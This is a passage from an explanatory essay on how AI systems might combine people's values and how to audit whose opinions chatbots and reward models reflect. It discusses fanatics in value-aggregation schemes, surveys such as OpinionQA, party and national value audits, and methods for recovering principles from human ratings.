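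The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally suggested this kind of parliament for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Cederborg thinks it works well enough there, because one moral theory rarely calls for hurting another. But among billions of people, some are bound to want to hurt others.

### Would fanatics change their minds?

A defender of CEV could reply that the AI acts on what people would want after reflection, and that few would still want to torture heretics. The CEV article gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to societies. Many fanatics might change in this way, especially those whose hatred depends on false beliefs about the people they hate.

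*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may endorse their values even after this kind of idealisation. Cederborg argues that this could happen because learning new facts needn't change what someone wants for its own sake. If a man values punishing heretics for its own sake, the AI can't correct him by pointing to an error. A method that always removed such values would be rewriting them, and its designers would have decided which values to rewrite. A reader who debated this with Cederborg gave only a 20% chance that idealisation would remove such views, though this was a rough guess.

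The essay reports an online survey that gives some evidence of what people want before any reflection. Researchers asked people in six countries whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They counted only people who agreed, said elsewhere that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. These people made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

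I would not read these figures as the share of people who would use the threat of hell to bargain in a parliament. The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, that the samples were not representative and that some respondents may have clicked through without thinking. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion. The question was about evil people, whereas the 1% in Yudkowsky's example want Hell for everyone else. A threat against a few people gives the others much less reason to make concessions. Still, some of these respondents probably meant what they said, and under equal variance a single person could be enough.

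### Protecting people from the group

One proposed fix is to let the delegates choose only actions that leave nobody worse off than if the AI had never existed. This would rule out hell, but Cederborg argues that it would rule out every other action too. If one person thinks a powerful AI that lets heretics go unpunished is worse than no AI at all, and one heretic objects to being punished, then anything the AI does will leave one of them worse off.

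The two people needn't be hateful. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who each feel a sacred duty to rebuild a temple, but want different temples built from the same stones. If each would rather have no AI than one that built the wrong temple, the AI may not build either temple, and it may not leave the stones alone either. Under this rule, a fanatic can't steer the AI but can stop it from doing anything.

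Cederborg traces all these problems to the way an AI serving a group adopts preferences about each person while giving that person almost no influence over those preferences. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. Nobody disagrees about anything else or has any view about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but it would leave him alone if it gave him a say over himself.

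Cederborg suggested in a 2023 post that an AI should count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This would take away the fanatics' threat, but the rule would need careful definitions, because an inquisitor may sincerely believe that forced conversion is good for a heretic. Cederborg says that an AI with such a rule no longer does what the group wants. That seems to be mostly a matter of definition, since people don't usually say that a country stops governing itself when its constitution protects individuals.

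Yudkowsky suggested a different safeguard, in case most of humanity turned out to be selfish. The AI would separately combine the idealised wishes of the people who contributed to building it, and use the result to approve or reject the plan based on everyone's wishes. If the plan was rejected, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore others' welfare if they had the power. This might remove many fanatics, but it would give the AI's builders a veto that nobody else had.

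### Will anyone build an AI like this?

In a comment on Cederborg's 2025 post, the alignment researcher Seth Herd objected that the first very powerful AI will probably follow instructions instead of acting on humanity's pooled wishes. He argued that an AI that follows instructions is easier to achieve, and that developers would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's.

Cederborg answered that building an obedient AI first wouldn't prevent someone from later building one that serves all of humanity. The CEV article recommends starting with a more limited AI. A coalition of governments that controlled such an AI might then decide to build the second kind, and might have to hurry if it was about to lose power. The coalition couldn't simply ask the obedient AI for the correct way to combine people's wishes, because different rules produce different "wills of humanity" and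 there is no independent fact about which is the real one.

Herd agreed with much of this but still thought researchers should study instruction-following first, because developers are already working on it. That order is sensible, but it doesn't make any of the rules for combining wishes safer. An obedient AI also has a simpler weakness, which is that a fanatic might be giving the instructions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come about this way.

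### Changing the population

All these examples assume a fixed population. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people could also control an AI by changing the population whose values it follows. Suppose one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, while another spends its money on weapons. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors.

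The AI has followed its rule correctly, because dead people no longer count. CEV has the same weakness, since it also counts only the living. Yudkowsky leaves out the dead because "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on, and because the living could still choose to take the dead into account. But the survivors of such an attack would have little reason to do so.

Baum thinks countries would rarely go this far, though they might be tempted to if the AI were powerful enough. They could also encourage some groups to have more children, force minorities to assimilate, or stop people from taking part. If AI systems counted as members of the population, someone could win by making copies of one that agreed with them. Baum also argues that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than others do, so an AI that counted everyone alive today would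 give those values less weight because of past genocides.

Baum considers some influence on people's values good, such as teaching ethics. To tell acceptable influence from unacceptable, designers therefore need a standard that doesn't depend on the values being influenced. One of Baum's suggestions is that the AI follow people's combined values only where this doesn't greatly reduce total well-being.

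### From humanity to a nation or party

Of Cederborg's examples, the majority that barely cares seems the most realistic for a nation. It requires only a government that gives an AI real power and a majority that mildly dislikes some minority, with no fanatics or unusual mathematics. If an AI with "national values" decided benefit claims, for instance, legal rights would protect that minority better than a more accurate survey of what the nation wanted.

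A party chatbot can't send anyone to hell, so threats matter less, but Bob could still have too much influence. On the invented party's single policy, with seven positions, scaling members' scores to equal variance gives a member who will accept only one position about 1.4 times the influence of a member who likes three, which is tolerable. But if members scored complete programmes covering 22 yes-or-no questions, one member who accepted only one version could outweigh the other 999. The party could avoid this by taking each question separately. With only two options, everyone who has a preference has the same influence, because their scaled scores for the two options always differ by 2.

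A party's population is also much easier to change than the world's, because new members can join without anyone dying. If 401 enthusiasts joined the invented party and took position 7, its median would move from 5 to 6, even though none of the original 1,000 members had changed their mind. The leaders could also choose a rule that suited them without changing the membership. Baum notes that designers can compare several defensible methods, pick the one that gives the result they want, and then defend it on principle. In the invented party, leaders who wanted position 6 could get it by weighting members by their distance from neutral, and could truthfully say that many people think strong feelings should count for more.

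## How can one test whose views a model expresses?

If members suspect that their party's chatbot leans towards the enthusiasts, they can ask it questions that a pollster has already asked the membership and compare the answers. This works even if they don't know which rule produced the lean.

### From a survey question to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that many later audits follow. The researchers built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew's records show how people in 60 demographic groups answered, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of Democrats, Mormons or widowed people, as well as those of the whole country.

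The auditor starts by showing the model a question and its possible answers, as respondents saw them. One question asks how much the ease of getting guns legally contributes to gun violence. The answers run from A, "a great deal", to D, "not at all".

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, so the auditor can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In one example, the researchers told an OpenAI model to answer as a Democrat. The logarithms of its probabilities were −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B and below −13 for the other two. Converted back to probabilities and rescaled to total 100%, these are 55% for A, 45% for B and almost nothing for C and D. If a company hides these probabilities, the auditor can ask the question several hundred times and count the answers.

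The auditor then calculates the same percentages for the real members of a group, and measures how far apart the two distributions are with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of positions that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Simpler measures ignore the order of the answers, so if everyone in a group says "a great deal", they give the same score to a model that says "a fair amount" and one that says "not at all".

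The distance can't exceed the length of the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues turn it into a score between 0 and 1 and average it over all the questions:

score = 1 − distance / (number of possible answers − 1)

The invented party's policy has seven positions, so the divisor is 6. Suppose the chatbot always answers 5. The 500 members at positions 4 and 6 would have to move one step to match it, and the 200 at positions 3 and 7 would have to move two. That is 900 steps for 1,000 members, or a distance of 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.9/6 = 0.85. The table gives the scores of some other chatbots.

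| What the chatbot answers | Distance from the members | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each position as often as members hold it | 0 | 1 |
| Always 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Any of the seven positions, at random | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Like the 160 members who replied to the party's request for comments | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Like the rival party | 1.71 | 0.72 |
| Always 7 | 2.10 | 0.65 |

The score clearly identifies the chatbot that always takes the most extreme position, which does worse than one that copies the rival party. But the best of the imperfect chatbots has no variety in its answers, and one that answers at random does almost as well. The chatbot that speaks for the 160 volunteers, the most likely kind of capture, is hard to distinguish from either of these by score. An auditor should therefore publish the average and spread of the answers with the score. The average makes the volunteers' chatbot easy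 to identify, since it is 5.9, compared with 4.9 for the party and 4 for the random chatbot.

### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues used the score in three ways. *Representativeness* is a model's score when the prompt mentions no group. *Steerability* is its score when it is prompted to answer as a member of the group. *Consistency* is the share of topics on which the model best matches the same group that it best matches overall.

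"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all long since replaced. Every model's opinions were further from those of the American public than the opinions of even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups studied. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Models with only basic training expressed views closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes. The views of OpenAI's models that had also learned from human feedback were closer to those of liberals and educated, well-paid people. This fits what OpenAI had published about its raters. Many were young and had degrees, and almost none were 65 or older. People over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers were among the groups whose views every model matched badly.

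Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's views. The researchers tested this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using whichever of three prompts worked best for each question. The improvement tended to be similar for every group, so the groups that a model had matched badly were still matched worse than the others. Models also had low consistency in which groups they matched across topics. For example, even the most liberal OpenAI models were closer to conservatives on religion.

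OpenAI's text-davinci-003 usually assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, and it almost always expressed approval of President Biden. Santurkar and colleagues say that it came close to embodying caricatures of liberals. But they measured a shift towards the answer that liberals give most often, which may not be the most distinctively liberal one, so their result doesn't show that the model favoured the views of the most committed liberals.

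### How later models compare

Newer models still vary their answers too little. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated Americans run on GPT-6-sol chose the same answer 97% to 100% of the time on three of five Pew questions.

Later models can get high scores on the OpinionQA measure. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied it to 144 questions from the World Values Survey and 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. Random answers would score 0.84 in the invented party, so 0.862 doesn't mean 86% of the way to perfect representation. The figure also can't show progress since 2023, because the questions and method were different. Liu and colleagues asked each model to write out percentages, such as 31% for the first answer and 4% for the second. A model could do this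 well because it has learned what surveys look like, and still give every user the same opinion.

Liu and colleagues offer a better yardstick, the average answer of people across all the countries. Although that average ignores where people live, it was closer to most countries than the model DeepSeek-R1 was. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt.

### Do the answers fit together?

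A chatbot could score a perfect 1 on every question and still misrepresent a party. Suppose 300 members of the invented party hold positions 6 or 7 on the policy, and 300 support a new tax. If the two views are unrelated, only about 90 members hold both. A simulated party in which the same 300 people held both would match the real one exactly on each question, but it would contain a large bloc of ideologues that the real party doesn't have.

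Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) propose a test for mistakes like this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They took 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. For each question with ordered answers, they calculated each group's average answer. They then checked, for every pair of questions, whether the groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They did this for both real and simulated people, and compared how well the two sets of correlations matched.

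| Source of the answers | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Human answers, shuffled between groups | −0.004 |
| Model trained on each group's Reddit posts | 0.090 |
| Model told to answer as a member of the group | 0.158 |
| One random half of the real respondents against the other half | 0.999 |

Both methods recovered very little of the pattern. Judged one question at a time, the model trained on Reddit posts did better for eight of the ten groups, so an auditor who looked only at those results would have picked the method that was worse at recovering the pattern. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the Reddit model's match fell to about zero, while the other's rose to 0.24.

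These results come from one small model, Phi-3 Mini, and larger models may do better. The test also compares averages between groups, so it wouldn't detect the imaginary bloc of 300 ideologues inside a single party. To detect it, each simulated member has to answer the whole questionnaire with earlier answers kept in view, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a next step. This is worthwhile because Bang and colleagues found that their simulated respondents' opinions were far more consistent across issues than real people's.

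### Does the wording decide the result?

Some models respond more to the layout of a question than to its content. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case in a basic version of the model Mistral Nemo, which supported every policy when "Support" was listed first and opposed every policy when "Oppose" was listed first. An auditor who used only one order would have recorded strong but puzzling political views.

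The finished chatbots that people use are steadier. Aldahoul and colleagues told 43 models to pretend to be a US voter, then repeated the questions with other wordings. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Among the 33 models that answered often enough to compare, kappa averaged about 0.7, whether the researchers changed the verb or dropped the pretence. They call the positions "essentially invariant", which overstates the stability. If support and opposition were equally common, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that about 15% of the answers had changed. That much change may make a claim about one policy unreliable, even though an average over dozens of questions can stay about the same.

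The choice of questions can matter more than their wording. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and also asked them about proposals from real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire and looked more centrist on the concrete proposals. The questionnaire results also depended on how the researchers compared models with parties. The models agreed most often with the Social Democrats and the Greens, but on a map based on how members of parliament had answered, the average model was nearest to two centrist parties, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte.

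### Judging essays instead of multiple-choice answers

People usually ask chatbots to write things rather than answer multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to writing. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on writing tasks before the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 tasks, such as a speech, a press release or an Instagram caption, and worded each request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, which gave 24,717 requests per model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it.

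For the neutral requests, the researchers put each model's average on a scale from −2 to +2 and compared it with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, which they took from popular voting guides. The table gives average distances over 97 proposals.

| Model | Closest party | Next closest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Social Democrats, 1.48 | Greens and Centre, 1.54 | Christian Democrats, 1.79 |
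| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Social Democrats, 1.45 | Greens, 1.51 | Christian Democrats, 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Social Democrats, 1.49 | Centre, 1.54 | Christian Democrats, 1.79 |
| Mistral Large | Social Democrats, 1.45 | Greens, 1.50 | Christian Democrats, 1.81 |
| GPT Chat Latest | Social Democrats, 1.52 | Centre, 1.52 | Left, 1.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | Social Democrats, 1.49 | Moderates, 1.49 | Left, 1.92 |

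No model was reliably closest to any party. The Social Democrats were closest every time, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, who led the right-wing government.

The distances are also hard to interpret because the voting guides record every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2, and never at 0. A chatbot that wrote perfectly balanced essays would therefore be between 1 and 2 points away from every party, and nearest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

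The neutral requests may not have been neutral either. The researchers' example of one is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. When the request was "neutral", no model wrote mostly against any proposal, even leaving NATO, leaving the EU or banning all pornography. The models may simply have taken the wording as a request to argue in favour.

These problems have less effect on comparisons between models on a single proposal, because all six models got the same requests. On making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the other five −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.46 and the other five +0.83. So a model can lean clearly on some issues even if its average distance from a party doesn't show it.

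Human coders had not yet finished checking Gemini's sorting when the study came out. The comparison uses official positions, so it can't show whether a model is closer to a party's activists or its voters.

### Audits of national values

Audits of how well a model represents a country's values usually compare its answers with the national average. This is a weak standard when most variation in values is within countries, but it can still show whether naming a country moves the model's answers toward that average.

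Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a version of Hofstede's questionnaire with 24 questions and six scales. They compared each model's scores with those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, adding up the differences across the scales for each country. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek's two models were further from China than from any of the other five countries.

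Naming a country brought seven of the eight models closer to the six countries overall. But when the researchers told the models to be French, all eight ended up nearer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States.

These distances depend partly on a constant in each scale's formula, which shifts all the models' scores up or down together. Luther and Brown had to choose its value, and they set it so that the middle score was 50. A different value could change which country a model is nearest to.

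*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models by asking them for advice instead of giving them a questionnaire. Three models received ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to move abroad and leave ageing parents. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The paper reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's values in ten countries, with the largest gap in Nigeria.

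That result probably shouldn't be trusted, because the audit seems to have used the wrong survey questions. It uses question 71 of the World Values Survey to measure deference to authority and question 75 to measure views on gender. But question 71 is about confidence in the government, according to the World Values Survey (2024) codebook for the United States, and the World Values Survey (2023) codebook for Germany lists question 75 as confidence in universities. The audit also uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, while Williams and colleagues describe it as a question about respect for authority. The audit relies on these three questions for its comparison in six of the ten dilemmas. The paper's claim that models treat Japanese users as more traditional than they are depends on the same comparison.

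The audit compares the effects of language and nationality without relying on the survey. Some prompts were in English and others in the main language of the user's country, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India".

| Prompt | Average individualism of the advice |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 |
| Local language, no country | 3.94 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 |
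| English, country stated | 3.71 |

Stating a country made the advice more collectivist. The drop from 4.23 to 3.71 may exaggerate the effect, because the rating models also had the user's country in their input, which may have affected their ratings. The two local-language rows differ by 0.20 points, and comparing them avoids this problem because the raters had the same information for both.

When the prompt stated a country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Because Claude and Gemini shifted in opposite directions, language made almost no difference on average.

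*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 101 World Values Survey questions, in 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to real answers from that country, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model's answers moved further away.

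| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| The user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Translating the questions changed the models' answers, but usually didn't bring them closer to those of people who speak the language. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons, though the gains were small. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score from 0.812 to 0.837. The researchers also asked the models for percentages and showed them five worked examples in the same language, which may have helped more than the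 language itself. For now, it would be unwise to assume that a model answering in a language shares the values of the people who speak it.

The last two rows matter more for a party. GPT-5.4 was much better at predicting people's answers than at giving them in character, so a model can predict a group's views well and still misrepresent them when speaking as a member. Asking "What would a typical member say?" only tests prediction. To test the chatbot, an auditor has to use the prompt that the party's users will get.

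### Committed and ordinary members separately

A low score shows that a model differs from a group, but not whether it has moved towards the group's most committed members. The auditor needs separate results for committed and ordinary members to find that out. Aldahoul and colleagues had these results because the 60,000 voters in their survey had said how strongly they identified with a party.

One study used 46 policy questions to place voters and models on the same scale. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Every model was on the Democratic side. The least liberal models, including two Claude models, were slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, while GPT-4o and a few others were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about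 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models leaned most strongly to the left on health care, climate, welfare and government spending. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

The models also resembled strong partisans in how consistently their answers fell on one side. The researchers coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal answers as −1, then calculated the variance of each person's answers. The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to giving about 73% of answers on the same side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models 0.60, which corresponds to about 82%.

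This suggests that the voter these models portray by default is unusually partisan. It isn't evidence of capture by committed Democrats, because the prompt asked for a US voter and mentioned no party. Someone could test whether a "Democrat" persona represents strong Democrats or all Democrats by using the same survey and changing one word of the prompt.

Some of the models' Democratic lean comes from the later stages of training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared basic and finished versions of three models. On the 2022 questions, two of the basic versions were near the centre and the third leaned Democratic, but all three finished versions were close to the average strong Democrat. The basic versions also gave a more even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as most voters do.

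### A protocol for detecting capture

A party that has promised to represent its members equally could check its chatbot as follows.

1. **Survey a random sample of members about their own views.** Asking what "the party" thinks would bring back the stereotypes. In the invented party, 100 replies would give the average to within about 0.2 points, provided that the people who don't answer at first get several reminders.
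2. **Record commitment separately.** Ask how many meetings members attended, how much time they gave and how strongly they identify with the party. Don't infer commitment from the position itself, or the test will find that people with extreme views have extreme views. Survey extra active members if the sample contains too few.
3. **Choose questions on which active and other members differ.** If both groups give the same answers, the test can't show which of them the chatbot follows. Include some questions on which the active members are closer to the rival party than the others are.
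4. **Ask the finished chatbot, with its real prompt.** Vary the wording and the order of the answers, and include writing tasks. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check a sample of the ratings.
5. **Compare the averages and the spread.** For each question, calculate:

tilt = (chatbot's average − all members' average) / (active members' average − all members' average)

A tilt of 0 means that the chatbot matches the membership, and a tilt of 1 means that it matches the active members. If the 160 people who sent comments count as the invented party's active members, their average is 5.9 and the whole party's is 4.9. A chatbot that averaged 5.5 would then have a tilt of about 0.6, which is (5.5 − 4.9) / (5.9 − 4.9). This ratio becomes unstable when the two groups nearly agree, so it is better to plot the numerator against the denominator for all the questions and use the slope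 of the fitted line.

A clear positive slope is a warning sign, but the underlying model could also cause it by exaggerating the party's differences from its rival, since active members are often the furthest from the rival party. The extra questions in step 3 help distinguish these causes. If the chatbot follows the active members even where they are closer to the rival, the party should check whose feedback and drafting went into it. If the chatbot moves away from the rival on those questions too, the model's stereotype of the party is the more likely cause, and the persona prompt is the first thing to change.

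## How can one test whose preferences a reward model or a written principle carries?

If the party's audit shows that its chatbot follows the active members' views, the party still doesn't know what to fix. The active members may have supplied most of the ratings, the reward model may have distorted a fair set of ratings, the drafters may have written their own views into the principles, or the underlying language model may have favored the active members' views from the start. Any of these could produce the same answers, so the party has to test each part of the specification separately.

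### Reading opinions from reward scores

A reward model will score any answer, so an auditor can show it a survey question with each possible reply in turn. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this with seven public reward models and 493 OpinionQA questions. This avoids a common problem with chatbots, which may refuse to answer or give an answer that isn't on the list.

To turn scores into percentages, Elle used the softmax function:

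share of an answer = e^(its score) / total of e^(score) over all the answers

If a reward model scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, those scores become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these shares with each demographic group's real answers, using the same distance-based score as audits of chatbots.

How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a collection of rated conversations on controversial topics, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. The average correlation between their group rankings was 0.67 over all groups and 0.91 among income groups. The models matched people from the American South, people with less formal education and people earning under $30,000 relatively well. They were further from some religious groups and people with more extreme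 political ideologies.

### Does this clear the extremes?

Elle found that members of extreme groups were among the worst matched. If such groups generally captured AI systems, their members should be among the best matched, so the result is evidence against that general claim. It also fits the earlier finding that language models with only basic training were closest to the views of moderates and people on low incomes.

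The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a reward model that gave every position the same score would produce a similar pattern. Each of the seven positions on the invented party's policy would get a share of one-seventh, and the model's match would be 0.71 with the 300 members at position 4 but only 0.5 with the 100 members at position 7. People whose answers bunch at one end of a scale always match such a model badly. An auditor could calculate each group's match with this equal-scoring model and report how much the tested model's match differs from it.

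The softmax formula can also make a reward model look more moderate than the chatbot it trains, because training with a weak drift penalty widens the gaps between the answers' shares. If the penalty had a weight of 0.1 and the chatbot started with no preference among the answers, the answer with a 67% share in the example above would end up with more than 99.9%. If that answer were extreme, the chatbot would be too, so the auditor should also record which answer scores highest.

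These seven reward models were trained on general-purpose data, most of which was not collected to represent a party or nation. The results may therefore not apply to a party that collects ratings from its own volunteers. Elle also gathered most of the results in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### Telling a reward model whose side to take

A prompt may do little to correct a party's reward model. Elle tried three kinds, which described a person from the target group, told the model to answer as one, or included a survey question that revealed the person's group. The effect sizes were tiny (0.06 to 0.15), and most of the reward models matched the groups better without any prompt.

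*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) offers an explanation for why asking a language model to rate texts as a member of a demographic group can bring its ratings closer to people's on one task and further from them on another. The prompt moved all of a model's ratings up or down together, and the direction did not reliably depend on the group. Without the prompt, models rated texts as less polite than people did, at 0.38 on average against 0.58, so the match improved when prompts raised the ratings, as they tended to do. On offensiveness, prompts that raised the ratings made the match worse.

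An improvement after such a prompt may therefore be luck. The party could check by running the same prompt with the rival party's name instead. If the model's ratings come just as close to those of the party's own members, the prompt has only made the model stricter or more lenient.

### The same ratings on a different base

Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model on comparisons between responses. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that the starting model influences the reward model's values. They studied ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

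In earlier work with one developer's reward models, the version built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the version built on Llama to "Freedom", although both were trained on the same ratings. More widely, reward models built on Llama scored words about achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma. This was a difference of degree, since words about relationships outnumbered words about achievement in the top ten for both families.

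Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models. The difference was surprisingly durable when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. One-word answers are very different from what people usually ask chatbots to write, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unclear. But the experiment suggests that the party could run a useful test by training two reward models on the same ratings from different starting models. If only one of them favours the active members' answers, the ratings can't fully explain that preference.

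### When two tests of one bias disagree

A high score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models' scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, with their tendency to prefer stereotypes. Models that scored higher were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race and religion (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). The race and religion correlations disappeared when the researchers compared models only with others from the same family, so the starting model may matter more than the benchmark score.

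Two tests of gender bias also gave conflicting results for the same reward model, ArmoRM-8B. One test swaps "he" and "she" in sentences about people's jobs, and the model preferred the female version 51% of the time, almost an even split. The other pairs a sentence that fits a gender stereotype with one that contradicts it, and the model preferred the stereotypical sentence in about two-thirds of pairs. This was the strongest such preference among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth.

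Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. A model that preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers could look neutral on the first test because the two preferences would cancel out. Another model, Skywork-8B, looked neutral overall on the second test, where it chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but it did so in 64% of the pairs about gender and 40% of those about religion. Results also depended on wording, since adding an explicit instruction on the pronoun test changed between 9% and 32% of individual decisions.

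These tests measure whether a reward model favours stereotypes, not whose opinions its scores reflect. But an audit for capture can fail in the same way. If the party's reward model favours enthusiasts on taxes and sceptics on housing, its average tilt could be zero, so the party should publish the result for each issue.

### Turning ratings back into principles

The party can also examine the ratings themselves. A file of 50,000 comparisons shows which answers members chose but not why, and it is too long to read in full. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for compressing such a file into a short list of principles. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then determines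 which answer each remaining rule favours in every comparison, and the method selects the rules that best predict the raters' choices.

The researchers check the list by giving it to a model and counting how often the model reproduces choices it hasn't seen. In one test, they reversed every choice in a dataset, so that the raters seemed to prefer worse answers. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list recovered from 65 comparisons.

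Findeis and colleagues also ran the method separately on two groups of raters born in different regions, who had unusual opinions of particular chatbots. One group's list favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail. Each list predicted its own group's choices better than the other group's. But the lists came from only 30 and 80 comparisons, and the researchers tested them on those same comparisons, so some of the rules may reflect chance. The differences were also about style rather than values.

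The recovered principles may not be the raters' actual reasons for their choices. Several lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well, and Findeis and colleagues warn that people could pick whichever list supports a prejudice about a group.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a program that learns 32 features on which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. A language model then describes each feature in words. The researchers estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding answer length constant. When used to predict the preferred answer across seven datasets, these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

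In data from LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss of overall performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed a known part of the data and measured the effect.

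A readable feature can still be misleading. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After looking at the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Anyone who infers a principle from members' ratings should read some of the comparisons behind it before saying what the members value.

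Ratings also can't show a preference between options that raters never had to choose between. If every answer the party shows its members supports the policy, no analysis of the ratings can identify the 100 members who oppose it.

### Rerunning the analysis by subgroup

Movva and colleagues test whether subgroups have different preferences by fitting their model twice, first with the same weights for everyone and then with a separate weight for each subgroup on a given feature. If the second version improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the subgroups differ on that feature. For example, raters with different politics differed in how they treated sustainability and spiritual reflections, and raters from different countries differed over advice to respect authority. In a large dataset even a trivial difference can pass this test, so the size of the difference also matters.

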